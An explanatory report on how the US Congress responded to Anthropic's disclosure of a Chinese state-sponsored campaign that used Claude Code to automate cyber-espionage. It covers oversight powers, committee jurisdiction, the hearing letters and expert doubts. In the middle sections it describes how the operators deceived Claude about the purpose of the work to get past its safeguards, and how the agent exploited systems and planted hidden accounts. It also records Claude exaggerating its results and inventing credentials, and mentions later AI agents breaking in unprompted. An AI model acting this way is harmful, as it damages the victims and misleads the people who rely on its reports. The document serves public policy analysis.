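# How the US Congress responded to the 2025 Claude Code cyber-espionage disclosure

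## How Congress can question an AI company

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Within five weeks, members of the House of Representatives had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, two senators had written to the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy, and two House subcommittees had held a joint hearing on 17 December. More incidents followed in 2026, including break-ins that AI systems carried out without anyone asking them to, and lawmakers again had to rely on private companies to learn what had happened. How much they could learn depended on long-standing rules about who in Congress may demand an answer and what happens to a company that declines to give one.

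### What an AI agent is

A chatbot answers a person's question with text, and the person takes any action that follows. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of a task by itself, using software tools, with little human direction. Both can use the same model, but an agent has additional software that turns the model's output into actions. The model picks a step, such as running a command or opening a file, and the software executes it and feeds back the result. The model then picks the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or a person stops it. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. A programmer who wants a fault fixed can leave it to search the files, change the code, test the change and try again.

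A chatbot can explain how to search a network for weak points, but an agent can do the searching itself. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) made this distinction in its letter to Amodei, saying that the Chinese group had built an attack system around Claude Code that carried out the intrusions, rather than just having AI draft material or suggest tactics. This was misuse, meaning harm that a person directs an AI system to do. Lawmakers started with Anthropic because the company that runs the agent holds much of the evidence in such a case in its records.

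### Oversight of a private company

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the usual definition of congressional oversight, which is the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programmes and policy. Private companies do not fit this definition well. Congress can question them under its broader power to investigate, which the Constitution does not state explicitly but the Supreme Court has inferred from the power to make laws.

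The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) gives two conditions for using that power. The inquiry must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose. An AI inquiry easily meets the second condition because the Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may look into "proposed or possibly needed statutes" as well as existing ones. A committee considering whether AI developers need a new law may therefore question an AI developer, though not merely to punish it.

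### From a public statement to a subpoena

The mildest tool is a public statement, which any member can make and any company can ignore. Any member can also send a letter, which is stronger mainly because it lists specific questions and a deadline for reply. The sender can publish the letter along with the company's answer, or note that none came. Rapallo (2026) points out in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that a committee chair's letter is no more enforceable than a minority member's without a subpoena. The chair's letter carries more weight because the recipient knows the chair may be able to issue a subpoena later.

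Companies often cooperate voluntarily. Rapallo, a law professor who once ran the Democratic staff of the House oversight committee, cites a drug-price investigation in which House staff collected 1.5 million pages of non-public documents over two years without subpoenas.

Any office can ask for a briefing, in which company employees talk privately with members or their aides. People may speak more freely in private, but the public learns only what the participants choose to pass on. In the House, the *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (2025) require a transcript of every hearing but only advance notice to members for a briefing.

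A request to testify is a committee's invitation to appear at a hearing, and it has no legal force by itself. The chair decides the subject, the date and the witnesses. Three Republican chairmen signed the letter requesting Amodei's testimony, and the ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) received copies. The chairmen asked him to confirm his attendance by 3 December and mentioned no penalty for declining.

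A witness at a House Homeland Security hearing submits a written statement, 48 hours ahead where practicable. Members then question the witness for five minutes each, alternating between the parties. Because the five minutes include the answers, there is little room for follow-up on a technical subject, and a witness can use up the time by talking slowly. However, the chair, in consultation with the ranking member, may let selected members or staff question a witness for longer, up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties.

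The chair may put witnesses under oath but does not have to. A sworn witness who wilfully lies about something material commits perjury if enough members are present (two, in the House). The Congressional Research Service explains that a separate statute makes it a crime to lie to a committee's inquiry even without an oath, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. This statute also appears to cover interviews with committee staff, so a company cannot lawfully mislead them even in a briefing it was free to refuse. Because the statute covers inquiries under a committee's authority, it is harder to apply to a false reply to one member acting alone.

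After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, which the committee prints with any answers it receives. They suit technical matters that a witness would need to look up. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee have 10 business days to submit their questions. The committee's rules set no deadline for witnesses to answer, so the questions have no more legal force than a letter.

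A committee that wants to compel testimony or documents starts with a subpoena, a legally binding order. In the House, nearly every committee lets its chair issue one alone. The Homeland Security chair must notify the ranking member first but does not need that member's consent. Only the chair of the full committee has this power, so of the three men who signed the letter to Amodei, only Andrew Garbarino could have followed it with a subpoena on his own authority. The Congressional Research Service finds that in the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent.

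House committees can also take depositions, which are sworn interviews held in private. Committee lawyers can conduct them without any member present, so depositions suit a complicated inquiry better than the five-minute turns of questioning at a hearing. For the 2025–2026 Congress, the House gave this power to every standing committee except the Rules Committee.

A company that objects to a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance. It has to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal. The full House or Senate can refer the case to federal prosecutors, since wilful defiance is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The federal appeals court in Washington counts any deliberate refusal as wilful, without requiring evidence of bad faith (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A conviction punishes the witness but may never produce the documents, and the Justice Department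 claims discretion over whether to prosecute. A civil suit, in which a judge orders the witness to comply, is more likely to obtain the information.

Both routes are rare. Rapallo counts 23 floor votes on contempt in the two chambers between 1980 and 2022. Company executives can still face contempt votes. In 2024 the Senate held Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, in contempt.

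### What a minority member can do alone

Democrats who wanted answers from an AI company in 2025 and 2026 could write to it, ask for a briefing and publish any answers they received. They could not open an official committee investigation, call an official hearing or issue a subpoena, because Republicans held the majority in both chambers.

The minority has more options inside a hearing. Its members get the same five minutes each as majority members. They also have a right to a separate day with their own witnesses, though the majority picks the date and can set it months later. In practice, Rapallo writes, the minority usually gives up that day in exchange for one witness on the main panel.

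House rules also let any committee member move to subpoena a witness during a hearing. The majority can vote the motion down, but only if enough of its members are present. In 2025, when Democrats on the House oversight committee moved to subpoena Elon Musk, Republicans had to delay proceedings until they had the votes to defeat the motion. Such motions occasionally pass. Representative Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, won a subcommittee vote to subpoena the Justice Department's file on the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein over the chair's opposition. The Senate has no equivalent rule, and a Senate chair can usually rule such a motion out of order.

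Rapallo argues that congressional minorities have more tools than they use, but concedes that they have little chance of forcing a subpoena through. In 2025, a letter from a lone Democrat could bring an AI company bad publicity, but the company faced a legal threat only if some Republicans joined in.

### Which committees have a claim

A committee can use these powers only on its own subjects, and an AI-enabled cyberattack falls under many headings at once.

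| Part of the incident | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cyber defence | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| The AI developer as a business | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Federal testing of AI models | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Spying by a foreign state | Intelligence | Intelligence |
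| Hacking as a crime, and the FBI's work on it | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| The government's own purchase and use of AI | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| China as a strategic rival | Select committee on the Chinese Communist Party | No counterpart |

*House Committee on Homeland Security*, a short guide from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists the cybersecurity functions of the Department of Homeland Security among that committee's subjects. But when the chairmen wrote to Amodei, they quoted their authority over "all Government activities relating to homeland security", and Anthropic is not part of the government. They could question the company to learn what the government should do, but a law regulating the company would probably have to go through other committees too.

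House Oversight may investigate almost anything, but House Rule X gives it only a narrow list of subjects for legislation, including federal procurement. The House China committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot approve bills. Its renewed mandate covers technological and security threats, according to *House rules package to renew China select committee* (Livesay, 2025).

Since the 1970s the Speaker of the House has been able to send one bill to several committees. For example, a 2015 information-sharing law protects companies that share data on cyber threats. A September 2025 bill to renew it went to Homeland Security and five other committees (Oversight, Intelligence, Energy and Commerce, Armed Services, and Judiciary), according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. Each additional committee is another place where a bill can stall. In hearings, similarly, each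 committee can examine its own part of an incident and leave the rest to others.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) said that about 80 committees and subcommittees claimed some part of cybersecurity, and proposed a single joint committee. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a national cyber strategy, had already recommended a permanent select committee in each chamber, modeled on the intelligence committees (Lawfare, *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Mandate to Fix Congressional Oversight*). By autumn 2025 Congress had adopted neither plan, either of which would have required existing committees to give up jurisdiction.

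### Federal agencies and the duty to report

Three federal offices recur in the letters and hearings. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The National Cyber Director, whom the Senate confirms, heads the White House office that coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Chris Inglis was the first director, according to FDD, a Washington research institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic had one of these agreements. The House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* that Anthropic's witness filed for the December hearing describes the agreement as unpaid and as covering tests before a model's release.

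None of the three could order an AI developer to report misuse, and in autumn 2025 no general federal law required developers to do so. The closest was the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which would require operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours. That duty could begin only once CISA issued a final rule, which the agency had delayed until 2026. Even then, the duty to report would fall on the organisation attacked, not on the maker of the attacker's tool.

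Securities rules require publicly traded companies to disclose material cyber incidents, but Anthropic was private and the break-ins were at other organisations. An executive order by President Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2015 information-sharing law, which lapsed for six weeks that autumn, protected companies that chose to share threat data but did not require them to share it.

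California had just gone further when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

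SB 53 probably would not have covered the campaign Anthropic reported, even if it had been in force. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, bodily injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Stealing data from a handful of organisations probably falls short of that. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, but in this campaign the human users did the deceiving. Reports under SB 53 go to California officials, who may pass them to the federal government but do not have to, so a member of Congress might still have to ask the company.

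## What Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic announced the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a 13-page report from the company's threat intelligence team. (Threat intelligence is information on attackers and their methods that helps others detect them.) Anthropic also posted a shorter summary under the same title that day, and employees added details in interviews. Most of what Congress knew about the campaign over the next few weeks came from Anthropic through the report, the summary or the interviews.

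### The main claims

In mid-September Anthropic detected suspicious activity by some Claude users. The company spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities it did not name. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

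Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, reports up to four successful intrusions. In some of them, the hackers stole sensitive information. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* confuses targets with victims, saying in its opening that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

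Anthropic estimated that Claude independently did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of an attack rather than the choice of targets. The company believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It also called the campaign the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

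Klein considered the September campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen. He told CyberScoop that in March hackers were still copying text out of chatbot conversations to build malicious software or deceptive emails. In June the company found an actor who used Claude during break-ins but directed each operation closely. In August it said that Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam, according to *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star.

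### The division of labour

The hackers began by building a framework, which is software that assigns tasks to many copies of Claude Code and tracks the results. People did this work, which Klein called the hardest part of the operation. An operator could then enter a target, click a button and leave the framework to start work on several targets at once. The operators also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

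Anthropic gave two worked examples of what happened next, with the time that the model and the human operator each spent.

| Stage of the attack | Claude working by itself | Human operator | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Which data to take |

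In the first example, Claude scanned the target's systems, listed the services running on them and found a weakness. It wrote and tested code to exploit the weakness, then produced a report. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading the report and approving the break-in. Claude then entered the network and began mapping it.

The second example starts later, when the hackers already held stolen passwords. Claude logged in, worked out how the database was organised, extracted account details and set up a hidden account for future access. It then sorted the stolen material by its value to an intelligence service. At the end, a person approved the final selection.

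Anthropic named three decisions that the operators made themselves: whether to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to reach more of a network, and what data to take and keep. In its summary, Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

Claude also kept detailed records during an attack, so that a different operator could resume it after a break. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning a hacker's Claude account does not close a hidden account inside a victim's network. The victim has to do that, and can do it only after learning of the break-in. Anthropic did not publish how many of the roughly 30 organisations it had notified.

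### The limits that Anthropic named

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator.

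The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malicious software of its own. This worried Anthropic, because if the attack was powerful because it coordinated common tools, less experienced groups could soon do the same. Klein's account of the framework suggests that such groups would have struggled to do so in 2025, since building it took skilled people and a lot of work. But software is easy to copy, and another group that obtained such a framework would not have to build its own.

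All the numbers cover only what the hackers did with Claude. Anthropic would have no record of any work they did by hand or with another company's model. It acknowledged this limit but wrote that the case probably reflected how hackers were using other frontier models. That inference was reasonable, since OpenAI and Microsoft had also reported state hackers using AI.

### The correction of 14 November

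The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak. The corrected version says that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report already had the lower figure, but anyone who read only the summary on the first day saw a speed hundreds of times too high.

The error mattered because Anthropic's full report cited the operation's speed as proof that a model was acting autonomously rather than helping a person on request. The lower, corrected rate of several requests per second still indicates that software was sending the requests, because nobody types that fast for long. However, it does not show how much of the planning Claude did and how much the hackers had written into the framework beforehand.

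### What outside experts doubted

The most common complaint was that outsiders could not check the report. Security companies that expose a hacking group usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist, writing as djnn, who said such a report would normally include the tools used, the kind of data taken and advice on who was at risk. Anthropic described the tools by type but did not name them.

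Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no information readers could act on, and that existing defences detected the techniques it described. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender agreed that AI-assisted attacks were a growing concern but said that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence.

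Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. She also asked how often people had to step in and how reliable the model's output was. She wrote that defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without these details.

Her questions matter for the figure of 80 to 90 percent because Anthropic never said exactly what it was a percentage of. The full report describes it as a share of "tactical operations" or "tactical work", and the summary describes it as a share of the campaign. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but published no calculation. The company's own examples do not match the figure if the measure is time. If the shorter times are paired with each other and the longer times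 with each other, the operator's share is about 3 to 5 percent, well below the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic gave for human effort. If the weeks or months spent building the framework are counted, the human share could be far higher. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of the share of steps Claude carried out once an attack was under way.

Other critics doubted that the campaign was much of an advance. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compares AI's role to that of older hacking toolkits, which were useful but did not make attacks much more severe. It also questions how useful the automation was if most of the attacks failed, and whether people using traditional methods would have succeeded more often. SC Media calculated a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent and noted that it could reflect either good defences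 or a weak method. Nobody can tell which without a comparable campaign run by people. A low success rate may also matter less to an attacker who spends only minutes on each target.

Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. This objection has lost more force since then than the complaints about evidence have. In 2025, an AI tool from the startup XBOW had already topped a leaderboard for finding security flaws, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real systems without anyone asking them to. Those later cases make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they cannot confirm what Claude did in September 2025.

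Some critics thought that Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that regulators would crush open-source models. He was replying to Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and said that people seeking "regulatory capture" (rules that favour an established company) were playing the senator. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta competed with Anthropic and had released many of its own models openly. The BBC noted that AI and security companies gain attention for their products when they report that hackers are using AI. Anthropic, which sells AI, did recommend it as a defence against such attacks. But it also admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards, which is embarrassing for a company to admit.

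The choice of Claude puzzled people too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that a Chinese state group wanting to stay hidden would more likely have built its own system than used one run by an American company with a strong security team. Saade speculated that the hackers may have wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives.

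John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, was not sceptical, and called the campaign "the tip of the iceberg" in Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Axios reported that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months and that the timeline had just shortened. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a position closer to Klein's, telling the New York Times that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI while people still directed the key elements.

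### Anthropic's reply and the question of corroboration

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. The company did not want to give them to the public. *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the company did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

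Sharing the indicators privately is a reasonable way to help defenders without showing the hackers what gave them away. Recipients could compare the indicators with their own records, but readers of the report and organisations that had no agreement with Anthropic could not, so private sharing does little to help outsiders judge the report.

Klein also gave some of the reasoning behind the attribution, which the report had left out. He said the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, their targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities, and they worked office hours. He also said there was other evidence he could not disclose. China rejected the accusation. On 14 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he did not know of the report but objected to accusations made without evidence. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that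 tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the issue to smear China.

No government intelligence agency had publicly backed Anthropic's attribution when SC Media examined the report. SC Media said this did not make the attribution wrong. An agency might agree with Anthropic but keep quiet to protect its sources.

Other companies had also published evidence that hackers were using AI models. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity described a China-linked group that used them to help run its operations, and included the technical indicators that Anthropic left out. Volexity cited the speed and variety of the group's campaigns, along with some nonsensical decisions that suggested a model had made them. OpenAI reported the same month that hackers had used its models to build basic malware. A week before Anthropic's announcement, Google said that hackers linked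 to Russia had used an AI model to generate instructions for malware during attacks on Ukraine. None of these reports was about GTG-1002, and none described an agent doing most of the work of a break-in.

According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 10 September 2026 that AI had directly executed or coordinated most of the malicious operations in its latest threat report, which covered about eight months. People often supervised these campaigns instead of doing the hacking. If that is right, the 2025 campaign was an early example of something that soon became common, though the evidence again came from Anthropic.

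### Who the victims were

Anthropic said the targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, in more than one country. It did not name any of them and would not be more specific when the BBC asked.

Anthropic wrote that the agent had obtained access to "major technology corporations and government agencies". It told The Wall Street Journal that the US government had not been successfully breached, so those agencies must have belonged to other countries. The company would not comment on whether the hackers had tried to get into any part of the US government.

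Anthropic did not say whether any of the targeted companies were American. Some probably were, since many of the world's largest technology companies are. The record of the December hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains two different descriptions of the targets. Logan Graham, the Anthropic witness, wrote that they were systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies", a phrase that could include American firms. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor on the same panel, wrote that the hackers had attacked multiple targets "across the United States". He cited Anthropic's report, which does not give the targets' locations. Some members of Congress also spoke of an attack on the United States, but the published evidence did not establish that either.

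The questions for Congress depended on whether any of the victims were American companies. If so, members could ask whether federal agencies had known and helped, and those companies might have had legal duties to their customers or shareholders. If all the victims were abroad, the main American questions were about Anthropic's safeguards and the use of an American product for foreign spying.

### What a member of Congress could check

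A member of Congress could check whether Anthropic's account was plausible. The tools were common, so any competent security specialist could advise on whether an AI agent could have run them as Anthropic described. Staff could also compare the summary with the full report, notice the correction about speed, and see that the main percentage was not clearly defined. Volexity's report showed them the kind of evidence a security company can publish in such a case.

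It was much harder for members of Congress to establish whether the campaign had happened as Anthropic described. Anthropic held the account records, the hackers' instructions and any calculation behind the 80 to 90 percent figure. The victims also had records, but members who did not know the victims' names could not ask for those records. Nor could members confirm the number of successful break-ins or judge the attribution evidence that Klein had declined to make public.

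Congress's most promising way to verify Anthropic's account independently was to ask federal agencies. Anthropic said it had coordinated with authorities, so members could ask the FBI and CISA what they had received from the company and when. The intelligence committees could ask in a closed session whether American agencies had reached the same conclusion about China. But an agency that had only Anthropic's data could do little more than check the company's reasoning. It would need its own intelligence on the group, or access to a victim's network, to confirm the account.

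Publicly, at least, Congress began with Anthropic's account of the campaign. In its 26 November letter to Amodei, the House Homeland Security Committee relied on Anthropic's report and press coverage of that report to describe what had happened.

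## The first letters from the House and the Senate

### Reactions in the first two weeks

Senator Chris Murphy responded the day Anthropic published its report. In a post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he wrote that "this is going to destroy us" unless the country made AI regulation a priority at once. He named no bill and did not say what the rules should require of a company like Anthropic.

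Yann LeCun also questioned the studies behind such warnings in the reply that accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. His worry that new rules would hurt open-source developers has some merit. Anthropic noticed the hackers because it could see how customers were using Claude. A developer that releases a model anyone can download and run cannot see this, so it would struggle to obey a law requiring it to detect and report misuse. But that is also a reason to worry about open models, because if the hackers had used one, its developer would probably not have noticed them.

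Murphy's proposal also faced resistance in the White House. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation, so a call for new rules based on the company's own report was unlikely to persuade him.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, was more concerned about Congress overriding the states. He said the industry, apart from Anthropic, was still pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules with no federal rules to replace them. SB 53 probably would not have covered the Claude campaign. But if Congress had blocked the law that autumn without a substitute, developers would have had no general duty to report even a much worse incident.

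Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted to use more AI to defend American networks. He told Bloomberg the week after the disclosure that human defenders could not fight off such attacks alone. The committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), a press release, quotes the interview and promotes two bills by Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee. One would renew a grant programme that helps state and local governments protect their computer systems, including those that use AI. The other would set up a task force on Chinese state-sponsored hackers, led by CISA and the FBI.

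The House passed both bills in November, but neither was a response to Anthropic's report. The committee had approved the task force bill in April and the grants bill in September, and the House had unanimously passed a version of the task force bill in the previous Congress. The campaign gave Republicans on the committee a new argument for bills they already supported. As the committee describes them, neither bill would require anything of AI developers.

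### The House letters of 26 November

On 26 November, Garbarino, Ogles and Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chairs the oversight subcommittee, wrote to three chief executives to invite them to testify on 17 December. The letters went to Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage; and Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange, which sells protection against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. All three had until 3 December to confirm.

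The letters shared much of their text, but those to Kurian and Zervigon were more specific about what to prepare. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Kurian to discuss how to secure very large cloud platforms, use AI to defend them and limit large-scale misuse of cloud resources. It asked Zervigon about encryption that can withstand quantum computers and about preparing government and commercial networks for it. The chairmen worried about "harvest-now, decrypt-later" operations, in which spies steal encrypted data and keep it until a quantum computer can read it.

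The letter to Amodei had no such list and set no topics beyond the title of the hearing. The chairmen wanted him to appear because of Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, which broke the news of the letters, reports that lawmakers wanted to hear how state hackers could use other AI tools in similar attacks and how AI could help defenders. Both questions are about the future, so Amodei could have answered them without saying more about what had happened in September.

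The hearing's title, "The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape", did not mention espionage either. The chairmen had a reasonable case for including cloud computing, since an AI agent could attack the platforms that hold government data much as it attacked other networks. Their case for including quantum computing was weaker, as they wrote only that adversaries "may seek to" combine AI-assisted hacking with quantum code-breaking in future. Members would have five minutes each, so covering all three subjects would leave less time for the one incident that the letters described in detail.

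### How much came from Anthropic's own report

The letter to Amodei contains almost no information about the campaign that did not come from Anthropic. Three of its four paragraphs on the incident summarise what the company had published, and all 12 footnotes cite the company's report or a Wall Street Journal story about it.

The summary was mostly careful. The chairmen wrote that Claude had handled 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical workload", which is close to the wording of Anthropic's full report, and they mentioned that the model had exaggerated its progress and invented passwords. They did not ask what the percentage measured or mention the security specialists who had been questioning the report for nearly two weeks.

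In the fourth paragraph, the chairmen wrote that the case mattered because state hackers could now do this with American AI systems "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". An oversight hearing might have tried to find out whether Anthropic's safeguards were strong and whether it had responded rapidly, but the chairmen seemed to have accepted the company's favourable account of itself before any witness had spoken.

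News coverage then presented some of Anthropic's language as the view of Congress. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* says that members called the incident "a significant inflection point", but in the letter the chairmen attribute that description to Anthropic's report and the press coverage that followed. Readers of the story could easily conclude that a congressional committee had reached that judgement independently.

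Other statements from the committee were less accurate than the letters. Its press release described the campaign as an attack "against the U.S. company", although the hackers had used Anthropic's product to attack other organisations. Garbarino told Axios that a foreign adversary had used commercial AI for "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement". This left out the people who built the attack framework and chose the targets, and made the campaign sound more autonomous than even Anthropic had claimed. The omission may not have changed what the committee did.

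### What the committee did not demand

The chairmen did not ask Anthropic for any documents, the victims' names, the hackers' account records or the calculation behind the 80 to 90 percent figure. They set no deadline for written answers and did not issue or mention a subpoena.

Lawmakers had some reasons to go easy on Anthropic. No general federal law had required the company to disclose the campaign, and if Congress punished it for doing so, other developers might keep quiet about similar cases. A public demand for the victims' names could also have embarrassed organisations that were still clearing hackers out of their networks. Committees also usually have little need to subpoena a company that hasn't refused a request.

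These reasons do not apply to simpler questions. The chairmen could have asked when Anthropic first told the FBI or CISA, how many of the roughly 30 targets were American, and what the main percentage measured. Anthropic would have had three weeks to answer in writing, and members could then have used their five minutes to follow up. Committee staff may have asked for some of this in private, but nothing in the public letter shows it.

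All three letters went to companies. The committee oversees CISA, so it could also have asked CISA what Anthropic had shared and whether the agency had helped any victims.

Quantum Xchange told Axios that Zervigon planned to attend, while Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment. The letters named the chief executives, but in its press release the House Homeland Security Committee said it was requesting testimony from "representatives" of each company, which allowed the companies to send someone else. Zervigon attended himself, and Anthropic and Google sent other employees, according to the committee's witness list.

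### The Senate letter of 2 December

Six days after the House letters, Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked six questions and requested answers by 9 January 2026 (Office of Senator Hassan, 2025). Hassan was a senior member of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and Ernst sat on the Armed Services Committee and its cyber subcommittee, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. They wrote in their own names, so the letter did not carry either committee's authority. But Ernst's signature made it harder for a Republican administration to dismiss the questions as partisan.

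The senators wrote to Cairncross because of his office's role in countering cyberattacks on the US government. They did not explain why they had not written to Anthropic, but there were good reasons to start with the government. Congress routinely oversees federal agencies, and only the government could say how it had responded to the campaign. A coordinating office was also a sensible place to ask about several agencies at once, though Cairncross would probably have to collect most of the facts from agencies such as the FBI and CISA.

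The senators asked when Anthropic had notified Cairncross's office or one of the agencies it works with. Anthropic had not made that date public, and it would have shown how long federal officials had to warn other possible targets before the public announcement in November. The senators made a small error in writing that, according to Anthropic, the operation "took place" in mid-September, which was when the company detected it. If the hackers had started earlier, they had longer to work before anyone could warn the victims.

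The senators asked which agencies were involved in the investigation and what specific help they were giving Anthropic and the affected organisations. The answer could have shown whether any agency had examined a victim's network or whether the government was relying on Anthropic's records.

**Did the hackers target US government agencies or contractors, and did they get in?** Anthropic had ruled out only a successful breach of the US government. That statement did not clearly cover contractors, which often hold sensitive government data on their own networks, so the senators asked about attempts and contractors. They did not ask about American companies that do no government work, so a full answer might not have shown how many victims were American.

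**Did the office know of similar attacks?** Anthropic believed its case was the first of its kind, but it could judge this only from what it had seen or what others had published. Intelligence agencies might have known of attacks that no company had reported. The most useful parts of an answer might have been classified, and the senators could then have received them but not made them public.

The senators asked how Cairncross's office planned to work with AI companies to limit attacks by AI agents and reduce the damage when they happen. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear how cybersecurity fitted into the White House's AI strategy. The administration's AI Action Plan said little about cybersecurity, although it directed agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure track and counter AI-related threats. Cairncross had taken over the office only in August, so the question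 was a chance for him to explain his plans.

**How could Congress help?** An agency can answer a question like this by asking for money, staff or new legal powers. This was the least demanding of the six questions, but it gave Cairncross a chance to say whether existing law was enough, for instance whether AI developers should have to report serious misuse.

The senators' most valuable questions were those about notification, the agencies and the targets, because Anthropic had not published the answers. Good answers would have given Congress some evidence from outside the company. However, the senators did not ask whether the government agreed that China was responsible, or whether any agency had checked how much of the work Claude had done by itself.

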